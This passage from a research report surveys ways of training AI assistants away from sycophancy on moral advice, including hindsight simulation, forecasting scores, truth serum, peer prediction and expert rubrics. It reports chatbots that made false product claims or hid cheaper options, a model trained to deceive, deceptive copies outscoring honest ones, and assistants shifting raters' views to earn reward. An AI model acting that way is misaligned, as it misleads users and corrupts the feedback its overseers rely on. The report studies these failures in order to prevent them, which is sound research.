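An ordinary rater sees the advice but not its outcome. Prat (2004), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, shows how this can push an adviser to conform even when the person judging the advice has no preferred conclusion. In his example, a fund manager chooses between shares in large established companies and small technology firms, and either is equally likely to do better. Half of all managers are good. A good manager always recognises when the technology shares will do better, but in the other case can only guess. A bad manager always guesses.

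Suppose the investor sees only which shares the manager bought. If managers followed their evidence, 60% of those who bought technology shares would be good managers, compared with 33% of those who bought the established companies. Every manager would then buy technology shares to look good, and that choice would be right 50% of the time. If the investor sees only the returns, managers look good by being right, so they follow their evidence and are right 62.5% of the time.

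Showing the investor both the shares and the returns doesn't help in this example, because buying technology shares looks at least as good whatever happens. When the impressive choice doesn't have that advantage, seeing the results does keep managers honest. Prat writes that "conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure", and a manager who makes the impressive choice without evidence for it will often fail.

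Raters may be impressed by an answer they don't believe. If they think that only a wise adviser would defend the mother's refusal against a worried family, an assistant could earn credit for defending it whatever the facts. For a forecast, a developer can avoid this by calculating the score directly from the outcome instead of having raters judge how wise the answer looks.

### Simulating the outcome

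Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) were concerned that a rater who scores advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and that the advice itself influences this prediction. An assistant can then earn reward by making the rater too optimistic. Waiting six months for each rating would be slow, and letting people follow bad advice to see what happens would be unethical, so in *RLHS* they simulate the outcome instead.

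Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, has four steps.

1. **Interaction.** A user asks the assistant for advice. In the main experiment, a customer asks a shop's chatbot about three products. The chatbot has a table of prices and features that the customer cannot see.
2. **Decision.** The customer buys one of the products or leaves without buying.
3. **Simulated outcome.** A language model predicts what happens next, for example that the television turns out to lack the 8K resolution the customer needed.
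4. **Rating.** The rater sees the conversation and the outcome, compares them with those from another shop, and picks the better service. Developers then train the assistant on these choices in the usual way.

The model that simulates the outcome must not be given the answer that the rater will score. Suppose the chatbot falsely claims that a cheap television has 8K resolution. If the simulating model were given this claim, it might describe a customer enjoying 8K films, and the false claim would earn as much reward as before. Liang and colleagues therefore leave the conversation out of the simulating model's instructions, so the chatbot's words can affect the outcome only by changing what the customer buys. The simulation may still contain mistakes, but the chatbot can't introduce mistakes in its own favour.

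A simulation that leaves out the conversation can still be inaccurate. If the simulating model underestimates how many people decline after leaving their homes, it will reward advice to move every time. Accuracy mattered little in the shopping experiment, where the benefit to customers fell only slightly when Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulating model with a much smaller one. But the shop had a table of product features to work from, and no such table exists for predicting how a particular mother will fare in a care home.

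### What the shopping experiments found

Liang and colleagues measured the real benefit to the customer, which they call true utility. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product without the required feature scores −1. A customer who buys a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product scores 1.

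Researchers began by training small Meta models with simulated customers and raters. Training one model on immediate ratings raised satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Hindsight training, which uses ratings given after the outcome is known, produced lower satisfaction (0.41) but higher true utility (0.18).

The researchers then recruited 200 people for a study with 10 shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and ten used one trained with hindsight. Participants rated the service straight after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. All participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used those choices to calculate the regret rate.

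| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Both chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, although one served customers far worse. More immediate ratings would not have fixed this, because participants could not yet see what was wrong.

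The shopping tasks had known right answers, because the researchers told each participant which feature the product had to have and the table showed whether it did. Participants brought no opinions for the chatbot to agree with. The study therefore shows that hindsight can remove the reward for false optimism, but it doesn't test whether hindsight removes the reward for agreeing with a rater's opinion.

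Liang and colleagues ran one test closer to sycophancy, measuring how far a model's answers shift when the user's stated preferences change. The original model scored 0.685, where lower is better. Ordinary RLHF on the shopping task raised the score to 0.700, and hindsight training lowered it to 0.667. The improvement is small, but it suggests honesty learned in one setting can carry over to others.

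### Training on real events

Forecasting lets developers train models on real outcomes. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to give probabilities for future events using only information from before each event. They scored its answers once the results were known. No rater judged the answers, so the model could not earn reward by agreeing with one.

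One common score for such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the mother has a 30% chance of a serious fall in the next six months, but an assistant says 10% because the rater would like to hear that she is safe at home. An honest forecast of 30% would score 0.49 if she falls and 0.09 if she doesn't, while the 10% forecast would score 0.81 or 0.01. Over many similar cases, the honest forecast averages 0.21 and the 10% forecast averages 0.25, so understating the risk makes the average score worse by 0.04. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes.

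Turtel and colleagues report that training improved their model's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error, the gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events occurred. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, extended the idea to a system that searches the web for evidence before it answers. They trained it on more than 2,100 settled questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. On 265 test questions, it scored 0.254 on a version of the Brier score, where lower is better. This was only slightly better than the 0.256 scored by Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger Anthropic model, but the system cost about a twentieth as much to run.

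Scoring the probability matters because a plain right-or-wrong reward creates problems of its own. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that such a reward treats a confident error and a cautious guess alike, so it can make a model's confidence less reliable even as its accuracy improves. *Costly transparency*, an economics paper, describes how an expert who expects people to check the result may choose whatever is most likely to prove right, which can harm the person advised if one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. An assistant that has to say whether the mother will fall would do best to answer "no" and would be right 70% of the time, but the son needs to know that she has a 30% chance of falling.

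### Delay, noise and luck

Forecasting researchers avoid long waits by using questions whose outcomes are already known and hiding anything published after each question's cutoff date. Xu et al. (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that the model may still have seen the answers in its training text. No comparable archive exists for personal advice, since hardly anyone records what an assistant recommended, what the person did and how it turned out.

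Advice also affects which outcome people see. If the son leaves his mother at home, he will never learn how she would have done in care. Similarly, participants in the shopping study who bought nothing received no further information. A developer could compare mothers who moved with mothers who stayed, but those who moved were probably frailer to begin with.

Single outcomes are very noisy. The mother with a 30% risk doesn't fall in seven cases out of ten, and the assistant that said 10% then gets the better score. A developer would need about 84 independent cases before the average advantage of honesty was twice its standard error, and each case would take six months. Rare checks must each carry more weight, which also increases the effect of chance. Xu et al. add that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to produce reasoning that rationalises whatever happened.

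Luck is a deeper problem for moral verdicts. Suppose two sons whose mothers are in the same condition follow the same advice to move them into a care home. One mother makes friends there, and the other catches an infection and dies within a month. Outcome scoring rewards the advice in the first case and penalises it in the second, although the assistant knew the same facts and gave the same reasons. In the 1970s the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel called this problem moral luck. For example, people blame a reckless driver who hits a child far more than an equally reckless one who hits nobody, even though only chance separates them.

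Averaging over many cases removes most of the luck from a forecast's score. Scoring moral verdicts this way also assumes that an act is permissible if similar acts usually turn out well. A utilitarian might accept that assumption, but someone who thinks the mother's refusal matters in its own right will not, because moving her against her will could wrong her even if she ended up safer and happier.

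### Tracing an outcome back to an answer

Even when the outcome is clear, a developer has to work out which answer contributed to it, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. The son may have asked the assistant for advice on six evenings, spoken to a doctor and argued with his sister. If the move goes badly, each of these may have contributed.

In one approach, *RELACE* (2026) tells a model where a sequence of actions ended and then measures how probable each earlier action looks given that ending. Its test tasks include a simulated household and a simulated online shop, where software records every step, whereas most of what leads to a family's decision happens outside the conversation. Even in forecasting, according to *AlphaBet* (2026), most outcome-based training treats each forecast as a separate event on a single date instead of following an inquiry as it develops.

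Asking users later how the advice worked out would avoid some of this, but they often don't recognise bad advice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs received thumbs-up more often than average. Some people who sent personal messages drafted by Claude regretted it at once, but most of those who acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed went on believing them. The researchers found no clear case of distorted moral judgment, but they caution that their method could detect one only if the user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation.

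### Advisers who influence whether anyone checks

Gentzkow and Shapiro assume that the chance of a check is the same whatever the adviser reports. *Media silence, feedback power and reputation* (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2014) drops that assumption. In its model, a newspaper has evidence of a corruption scandal that may not be real. If the newspaper publishes the story, an investigation establishes the truth with probability μ. If it prints something routine instead, nobody finds out whether the scandal was real. As in the earlier model, the newspaper wants readers to think it is high-quality.

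The newspaper never invents a scandal, because an investigation might expose it, but it sometimes suppresses a real one, and it does so more often when an investigation is more likely. Using the same figures as before, an 80% accurate newspaper with an even chance of being high-quality suppresses about 6% of its evidence of scandal if the truth comes out after half of published stories, and 12.5% if it comes out after all of them. (These percentages are also this report's own calculations from the published formulas.) Suppression increases when the newspaper has a better reputation. If readers begin 75% confident that it is high-quality and the truth comes out after every published story, it suppresses 37.5%.

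This result qualifies Prat's view that more information about consequences can only help. That information helps if the adviser can't avoid producing it, but an assistant often can, by choosing claims that nobody will test. For example, it could tell the son that his mother is "someone who needs her own front door" instead of giving the probability of another fall. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) lists unverified claims as one of four ways language models show indifference to truth, and reports that RLHF makes this indifference significantly worse overall.

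Liang and colleagues found an example in a model they trained. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two of the three machines had them, at $770 and $950. The chatbot said that only the $950 machine did. The customer bought it, and it had adjustable racks. The rater saw only this outcome, which did not reveal the cheaper option. In other runs, Liang and colleagues gave the rater information about all the products, which solves this problem but is rarely possible outside a simulation.

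Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez show that silence becomes less attractive if the truth may come out anyway. If half of published stories get checked, a chance of about 7% that readers will learn of a suppressed scandal is enough to make the 80% accurate newspaper with an even chance of being high-quality report honestly. A developer could apply this by asking the assistant for the same forecasts in every case, such as the risk of a fall, a hospital stay or a serious loss of mobility. The assistant then couldn't avoid a check by leaving out an awkward subject.

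### The factual and moral parts of the care-home question

For the son's question, the developer can score the assistant's forecasts about falls, care and recovery against what happens, and leave the rater to judge only the moral part. For that part μ is zero, because nothing that happens to the mother will show whether her consent should have outweighed her safety. The assistant therefore has as strong an incentive to agree with the rater on the moral question as it would without outcome checks.

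Honest forecasts help most if the rater's 0.7 comes from doubt about the danger rather than about consent. Such a rater believes that only grave danger justifies overriding a refusal. If an assistant reports a low risk and then calls the move permissible, the rater can see that the answer contradicts this principle without waiting for the outcome.

Honesty about the facts is of some use even to a rater whose doubt is about consent, because the assistant can't make an agreeable verdict look stronger by exaggerating or hiding the risk of a fall. Any disagreement that remains is about values. But a good record on falls is little evidence of how well the assistant weighs consent. An insurer's statistician might forecast falls very well without having thought about when a family may overrule someone. Training could also produce an assistant that is accurate about falls and agreeable about consent,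 since it rewards the two separately and the two kinds of claim are easy to tell apart. The small drop in sycophancy after hindsight training gives some hope that honesty about facts would extend to moral verdicts, but nobody has shown that it does. The son may still trust the assistant's verdict because its forecasts were good.

Deciding which outcomes to record is also a moral choice. Hospitals count falls and fractures, but no one routinely counts how often a person misses her own kitchen or feels that her son betrayed her. An assistant that earns reward for preventing falls will learn to recommend the care home. The developer could ask the mother after six months whether she approves of the move, but her answer would be another moral judgment, and living in the home might have changed her view.

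## What can stand in for an outcome on a moral question

The moral part of an answer has no outcome to be scored against, so a developer has to compare it with another judgment. Candidates include the rater's verdict after more thought, the moral opinion of later generations, and what other people say about the same case. Any of these can differ from the rater's first reaction, so matching that reaction no longer guarantees a reward.

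### The rater's own later judgment

Scoring an answer by later endorsement takes four steps.

1. The rater reads the son's message and puts the probability that overriding the refusal would be wrong at 0.7.
2. The assistant answers, and includes its own probability that overriding would be wrong.
3. Over the next week the rater reads the mother's medical notes, finds out what carers could do for her at home, and studies the best argument against their own first view.
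4. The rater gives a final verdict of "wrong" or "permissible", and the developer uses the Brier score to compare the assistant's probability with it.

The assistant earns the most reward by stating how likely this rater is to reach a final verdict of "wrong". If moral truth is whatever people would endorse after suitable reflection, that verdict comes close to the truth. For a moral realist, it is only evidence of the truth, though probably better evidence than the rater's first reaction.

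The remaining reward for agreement depends on how many raters really reconsider. Suppose a share r of them rethink the case and are equally likely to reach either verdict, while the rest repeat their first verdict. An answer that matches a rater's first verdict then has a probability of 1 − r/2 of being endorsed in the end, and an answer that opposes it has a probability of r/2. If a fifth of raters reconsider, agreeing answers are still endorsed 90% of the time and opposing ones 10%. If half reconsider, the figures are 75% and 25%.

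A week of reading is expensive, but a developer can save money by auditing a random sample. Suppose training uses 10,000 answers, a quick rating takes two minutes and a considered one takes two hours of work. Considered ratings for every answer would take 20,000 hours. Quick ratings for all of them and considered ratings for a random 5% would take about 1,333 hours. The developer then corrects the score of each audited answer:

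score = quick rating + (considered rating − quick rating) / 0.05

Answers outside the sample keep their quick rating. Suppose an agreeable answer would get 0.8 from a quick rating and 0.5 from a considered one. It scores 0.8 if nobody audits it and −5.2 if somebody does. Its expected score is 0.5, so on average the assistant gains nothing from the extra 0.3 that agreement earns in the quick rating. The assistant must not be able to tell which answers the developer will audit, so the developer should draw the sample after it has answered.

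This method adds noise to the scores. A single score in this example has a standard deviation of about 1.3, which falls to 0.013 for the average over 10,000 such answers. Auditing 1% of answers would cut the work to 533 hours but more than double the noise.

### Predicting slow judgments from fast ones

The audited cases can also train a model to predict considered judgments from quick ones. Evans, in *Predicting Slow Judgments*, recommends collecting easily obtained signals most often and the slowest judgments least often. On its page of the same name, Ought, a research group that worked on the project, compares predicting slow judgments to distillation, which means training a fast system to predict the results of a slower human process.

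In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues collected fast and slow judgments from more than 800 people, who gave the probability that a statement was true. Some statements compared quantities, for example that the drive from London to Amsterdam is shorter than 371 miles, and others came from American politics. For the quantities, participants had 15 seconds for a fast judgment, another 60 to revise it and another 180 to reach a slow one. For the political statements, they had more time and could search the web.

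The researchers then hid most of the slow judgments from their algorithms and tested how well the algorithms predicted them. The table gives the mean squared error of one of the two best methods, where lower is better.

| Slow judgments available for training | Quantities | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| 10% of cases | 0.107 | 0.126 |
| 3% of cases | 0.114 | 0.127 |
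| None (always guess 50%) | 0.138 | 0.137 |

On questions about quantities, the method kept about 60% of its advantage over guessing when it had only 3% of the slow judgments. On political statements, its advantage was small to begin with. Evans and colleagues say that their dataset has serious limitations. People's fast and slow judgments differed less than the researchers had hoped, which makes fast judgments look like a better substitute for slow ones than they would be on a question where reflection changes minds. The method in the table also ignored the wording of each question and pooled what people had said about it, so it could not make predictions about a question that nobody had yet judged.

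An assistant that learns to predict slow judgments will also learn people's hesitations and mistakes. Evans and colleagues tested a hypothetical predictor that knew every right answer and assumed people would give that answer with full confidence. It did much worse than guessing 50% every time, with an error of 0.216 on quantities and 0.242 on political statements, because people often stay unsure or get the answer wrong.

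These questions all had factual answers. The researchers also asked scientists how useful particular papers were for their own work, which is closer to a moral question because it has no answer key, but they didn't collect enough data to use. They struggled to find a payment scheme that would stop crowdworkers from entering 50% for everything or looking up the answers, so they recruited volunteers who wanted to improve their judgment. Paying raters to reflect is even harder on a moral question, because a rater who skips the reading and repeats their first verdict looks the same as one who thought hard and kept it.

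### The direction of moral opinion

A longer delay might help where a week does not, since societies have abandoned moral views that most of their members once held. Researchers can't wait a century for a training signal, but they can use changes in moral views that have already happened.

For *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 38 gigabytes of books, legal texts, newspapers and other writing from 1221 to 2022. They used it to train two versions of Meta's Llama 3 for each century from the 13th to the 21st, to stand in for the people of that century. The researchers gave a model about 5,100 questions on moral dilemmas, values and worldviews and reduced its answers to a profile of 19 numbers. They can measure how similar an assistant's profile is to the profile for any of these centuries.

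*ProgressGym* sets three tasks:

- **PG-Follow** trains an assistant on the preferences of each century in turn and scores how closely its profile matches the current one.
- **PG-Predict** gives the assistant the same information but scores its closeness to later centuries as well, with more weight on those further ahead.
- **PG-Coevolve** also trains the human stand-in on the assistant's output, so that each influences the other. The score depends on how close the stand-in's values come to those of later centuries.

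Researchers can attempt these tasks by retraining the assistant on the latest preferences at every step, or by extrapolating from past changes and training it on the preferences that the trend implies for the future. On PG-Predict, extrapolation did better with RLHF, by 29.5 to 23.3. With direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, retraining on current preferences was slightly ahead, by 31.7 to 31.3. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory.

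They also report that the historical models could reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. One likely reason is that Llama 3 had learned from modern text before the researchers trained it on text from the 13th century. The researchers also used a modern language model to clean the old texts and put them into modern English, which could have introduced modern assumptions. Almost all the documents were in English, so they provide little evidence about moral change elsewhere.

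The score that *ProgressGym* calls a measure of progress measures closeness to what came later and does not test whether values improved. In the same data, religious themes peak in the 16th century and fall sharply after the 17th. A devout reader could call that fall a decline and a secular reader could call it an advance, but an assistant that predicted it would earn the same reward either way. Early in the 20th century, many educated people in Europe and the United States came to support eugenics. An assistant from 1880, scored against the opinion of 1920, would have done well by predicting that change and badly by condemning eugenics.

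The same problem affects the care-home question. People may come to respect old people's refusals more, or a shortage of home carers may make families more willing to overrule them. An accurate forecast of either trend would predict what people will think without answering the son's question about what he may do.

A defender of this approach could count only changes that came about in good ways, such as people learning new facts or listening to those whom a practice harmed. Abolition looks like progress partly for such reasons. But the developer would then need a standard for telling good ways of changing one's mind from bad ones, and that standard, more than the historical trend, would determine what counts as progress. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge another limit, that methods based on past data may amplify existing moral ideas without producing new ones, and suggest AI assistance with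 moral philosophy as an alternative.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Other people's answers are available immediately, but rewarding agreement with the majority would only replace one stance with a more popular one. The Bayesian truth serum, which the economist Dražen Prelec published in 2004, avoids this by rewarding answers that are more common than people predicted. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) explains the method and adapts it to language models.

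Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The score has two parts:

information score = ln(actual share giving your answer / predicted share)

prediction score = a × ln(p / a) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − a))

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. In the second line, a is the actual share of respondents who chose one of two answers and p is your prediction of that share. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

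Suppose a developer asks 100 raters about the care home, and 60 say "wrong" while 40 say "permissible". Those who say "wrong" expect 20% of raters to say "permissible", and those who say "permissible" expect 35%. The geometric mean of all 100 predictions is 25%, well below the actual 40%.

| Rater's answer | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (60 raters) | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.31 |
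| Permissible (40 raters) | +0.47 | −0.01 | +0.46 |

The minority does better because its answer is more common than the group expected. (The totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.)

The scoring rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. As in the example, a rater who finds the move permissible will usually expect more people to share that view than a rater who finds it wrong would expect. The first rater therefore thinks the rest of the group is likely to underestimate how common the answer "permissible" is, so reporting it offers the best expected score.

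This argument assumes that the group is large, that its members want a high score, and that they start with the same beliefs about how opinion might be distributed, so that they differ only in what they infer from their own opinions. Under these assumptions, honest reporting is an equilibrium. But raters from different moral traditions may well start with different beliefs about what other people think.

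Even when the assumptions hold, the method rewards honest reports whether or not the reported opinion is right. Mytsyk and colleagues point out that the scores would be the same if every respondent reported the opposite of what they believed and adjusted their predictions to match. If everyone in a slave-owning town said slavery was permissible and expected everyone else to agree, every score would be zero.

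On moral questions, an opinion can also be more common than people expect for reasons unrelated to insight. Many people may privately think that a family can overrule a frail parent but not say so because it sounds callous. People would then underestimate how common the opinion is, and it would earn a high score whether or not it was correct.

### Truth serum and peer prediction with language models

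Mytsyk and colleagues use the formula to reward an assistant without human raters. They give a model a true-or-false question and a user's opinion, then sample 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction. They treat the 64 responses as the group of respondents.

After training, the user's opinion changed the answer of SmolLM3, a small open model, on 4% of test questions, down from 23%. Its accuracy when the user gave an opinion rose from 80% to 93%. The same training did not significantly improve Llama 3.2, Qwen3 or Gemma 3 on this test, although Qwen3 had less sycophancy to remove. Each result comes from a single training run, and the method used about 80 times as much computation as simpler methods that learn from known answers.

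Mytsyk and colleagues also cannot explain why rewarding only the predictions, with no direct reward for the answer, reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full score. When they rewarded only surprisingly common answers and ignored the accuracy of the predictions, the model eventually gave the same answer to everything. They note that if all 64 responses side with the user and predict that the others will too, each scores zero and training does not change the model.

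Their closest test to a moral question was a set of conversations in which a user pushes a stereotype for five turns. All five models they trained held their position for longer on average across these and two other kinds of conversation. But the right answer to every stereotype question was "false", so a model could get full marks on that part by always giving that answer.

This training aims to make a model report its own belief instead of the user's. If earlier training has taught the assistant that raters condemn overriding a refusal, that verdict has become the assistant's own belief, and the truth serum will reward it for keeping that verdict when the son objects. Mytsyk and colleagues say that their reward would preserve a model's errors where its beliefs were wrong. Scoring human raters with the formula gives them a reason to report their real opinions, but the assistant can still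 earn reward by agreeing with those opinions.

Peer prediction, a wider family of methods that includes the truth serum, can also work on long written answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, ask several models the same question, then have a separate model, the expert, estimate how likely one model's answer is before and after reading another's. The answer that the expert reads earns

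score = ln(probability after reading it) − ln(probability before)

The score is 0.41 if the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and −0.69 if a misleading answer lowers it from 0.2 to 0.1. The reasoning is that an informed, honest answer contains information about the world, which helps predict how other informed models will answer.

The researchers first trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers. Training it on peer-prediction scores then recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert was about 60 times smaller than the Llama model. Judges that rated answers directly did worse than chance at spotting deceptive models five to twenty times their size.

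The method was much less reliable outside science. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy across subjects was 0.80 in mathematics but only 0.02 in the humanities, and it was −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' starting beliefs differ more outside scientific subjects. Their basic proof assumes that the models and the expert share those beliefs, and a second proof relaxes that assumption only for large and varied groups.

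A further problem with moral questions is that two assistants that both put consent first will give answers that predict each other well, whether or not consent should come first. In an experiment with four copies of a model, deceptive copies judged with one expert scored worse than honest ones when they were a minority, but better when they made up half the group or more. A much smaller expert was harder to fool.

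### When the later judge has the same stance

All these substitutes can preserve the stance they were meant to replace. A rater who says "wrong" both today and next week may have confirmed a sound judgment or kept a prejudice, and the final verdict is the same either way. *ProgressGym* does not penalize an assistant for a mistake that people made in every century. In peer prediction, models that learned from similar ratings can share an error, and each model's answer can still help the expert predict the others' answers.

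A developer can at least test whether raters are defending their first reaction. Half of the raters, chosen at random, could record a verdict both before and after the week of reading, while the others record only a final one. If the first half's final verdicts are closer to the group's usual first reaction, recording an early verdict is affecting their judgment.

Taking the final verdict from someone who has never rated the case before would be better still, because the assistant then gains nothing by working out what a particular rater thinks. But it can still earn reward by agreeing with the population the judges come from. If 70% of the available judges would say "wrong" after careful thought, an assistant that always says "wrong" wins 70% of the time.

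### When the assistant has shaped the judgment

The other objection is that an assistant can raise its score by changing the rater's opinion. If its answer persuades the rater that moving the mother is permissible, the rater may endorse the answer a week later for that reason alone. Such influence does not reliably fade with time. When answers led Claude users to act on false beliefs, most of those users kept the beliefs, so scoring by later endorsement would have counted most of those answers as successes.

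PG-Coevolve is an attempt to study this influence over centuries. Qiu and colleagues know what people in later centuries valued without any assistant's involvement, so PG-Coevolve can detect an assistant that holds back moral change. If AI systems take part in the moral arguments of the coming century, nobody will have a record of what people would have valued without them.

The truth serum can even give an answer a higher score because an AI system persuaded raters to choose it. Suppose a widely used assistant persuades people in private conversations, and the share of raters who say "permissible" rises from 40% to 55%. If people don't notice the change and still predict that 25% will say "permissible", the information score for that answer rises from 0.47 to 0.79.

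The usual remedy is to use later judges who never saw the assistant's answer. They get the facts of the case from another source and reach a verdict, which the developer then compares with the answer. Liang and colleagues used a similar protection when they hid the chatbot's words from the model that simulated outcomes. For moral judgments, this protection weakens as more people use AI systems, because a judge who hasn't seen the answer may have discussed similar cases with the same assistant. A developer could also collect considered judgments on a set of cases before releasing an assistant and score later versions against them, though these judgments would include whatever mistakes people were making at the time.

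A developer can measure the influence of a single answer by randomly assigning which judges read it. Suppose 70% of judges who haven't read an answer defending the move say "wrong", compared with 55% of those who have. The answer lowered the share saying "wrong" by about 15 percentage points. The developer still doesn't know whether that is a fault, because the answer may have flattered or frightened the judges, or it may have pointed out that the mother made her promise before she knew what living alone with failing memory would be like.

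Judges who never see the assistant's answer cannot be manipulated by it, but they cannot learn from it either. An assistant that noticed something everyone else had missed would lose reward for disagreeing with them. To avoid this, the developer could give later judges the answer's facts and arguments in neutral wording, without the verdict. A good argument could then change their minds, but the assistant could still influence them by choosing which arguments to include.

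## Scoring the reasoning instead of the conclusion

A developer can leave the assistant's verdict out of the score, whereas the substitutes for an outcome all compare it with somebody else's. Raters then mark only how well an answer identifies and weighs the relevant considerations, so "wrong to override" and "permissible" can both earn full marks. If this works, matching the rater's stance doesn't raise the score, and nobody has to know which verdict is right.

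### Step-by-step supervision in mathematics

The idea comes from work on math problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of training a reward model. Outcome supervision labels a whole solution by its final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning still counts as correct. Process supervision labels every step. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and the reward model learned to predict those labels. Its score for a solution is the probability that every step is correct.

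The researchers then used the reward model to pick the best of many candidate solutions. It picked a correct solution for 78% of problems from a standard test set. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it did so 73% of the time, compared with 64% for a reward model trained on final answers. They did not use the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the study doesn't show what happens when a model learns to get high scores from a step-checker.

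A wrong step is easy to identify in mathematics. One problem in the study concerns a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. Calling the numerator x gives 5x = 2(3x − 7). If a solution continues with 5x = 6x − 7, anyone who knows algebra will agree that the step is wrong, whatever answer they expected. The correct answer is known to be 14, so a solution that ends in 7 must contain a mistake. Lightman and colleagues used known answers to pick out convincing solutions with wrong answers and send them to labellers. Later methods need no labellers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one that has a model finish a solution many times from a given step and labels the step by the fraction of attempts that reach the known answer.

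A rater can check some steps of an answer to the son in this way. "She forgets her tablets, so she can't understand what moving would mean" is a bad inference whichever verdict the answer reaches. A rater can't check "Her safety matters more than her refusal" the same way, because people who reason equally carefully disagree about it and there is no known answer that would show it to be mistaken. Steps can be hard to check even outside ethics. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), when AI systems carry out practical tasks, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, and researchers have to estimate this from how the task turned out.

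### How MoReBench scores moral reasoning

When a case has no known answer, a developer can ask experts to write down what good reasoning about it would include. For *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, with 20 to 49 criteria for each. An AI system advises a person in 59% of the scenarios and has to act itself in the rest. A second expert reviewed each scenario's criteria, with instructions to remove any that assumed moral claims many philosophers reject.

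The criteria fall under five dimensions.

| Dimension | What a good answer does | Share of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Finds the relevant considerations and states its assumptions | 38.6% |
| Logical process | Explains how the considerations interact and why some count for more | 24.2% |
| Helpful outcome | Makes clear what the options are and what they involve | 16.1% |
| Clear process | Reasons systematically and gives support | 13.1% |
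| Harmless outcome | Avoids illegal or harmful advice | 7.9% |

Every criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, leaving out zero. A weight of +3 marks something without which an answer is fundamentally flawed, and −3 marks an error that makes it actively harmful, deeply unethical or invalid. An answer gets credit for meeting criteria with positive weights and for avoiding those with negative weights:

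score = (weights of positive criteria met + weights of negative criteria avoided) / (sum of all weights)

The formula uses absolute values, so a −3 criterion counts as 3. The score runs from 0 to 1, but Chiu and colleagues report model scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

### A rubric for the care-home question

A rubric of this kind for the son's question might have six criteria, with weights that add up to 16. The table applies it to two answers, one for each verdict.

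| Criterion | Weight | "Wrong to override" | "Permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the conflict between the mother's refusal and her safety | +3 | Met | Met |
| Considers whether she can still understand the decision | +3 | Missed | Met |
| Bases its view of the danger on the facts given | +2 | Met | Met |
| Explains why one consideration outweighs the other in this case | +3 | Met | Met |
| Discusses an alternative, such as carers visiting her at home | +2 | Met | Missed |
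| Advises the son to trick or force his mother into moving | −3 | Avoided | Avoided |
| **Score** | | **13/16 = 0.81** | **14/16 = 0.88** |

A rater who puts the probability of "wrong" at 0.7 should still give the higher score to "permissible" here. Either answer could reach 1.0 without changing its verdict. The first would have to discuss the mother's understanding, and the second would have to explain why visiting carers would not be enough.

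### Does the rubric favour a verdict?

Chiu and colleagues tested this on 30 of their cases. Six experts each wrote arguments of low, medium and high quality for some of the cases, defending a conclusion that the researchers had assigned at random. Five other experts then wrote high-quality arguments for the opposite conclusion. The rubrics separated the three levels of quality, so they still rewarded good reasoning. The two sets of high-quality arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56).

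This is encouraging, but the sample was small. Based on the published statistics, the difference has a margin of error of about 0.07, so the test could easily have missed a modest advantage for one set.

The random assignment also hides one kind of bias. Suppose every rubric gave an extra 0.2 to arguments for the verdict its author preferred. Since chance decided which group argued for that verdict, each group would have received the bonus in about half the cases, and the averages would still have been nearly equal. To detect this bias, researchers would need to ask each rubric's author which verdict they favour, collect several good arguments on both sides of the same case, and check whether the author's side scores higher.

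A language model, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b, decided whether each argument met each criterion. On a separate set of answers, it agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. But that comparison measures only how often the model makes mistakes, so most of its mistakes could still favour one verdict.

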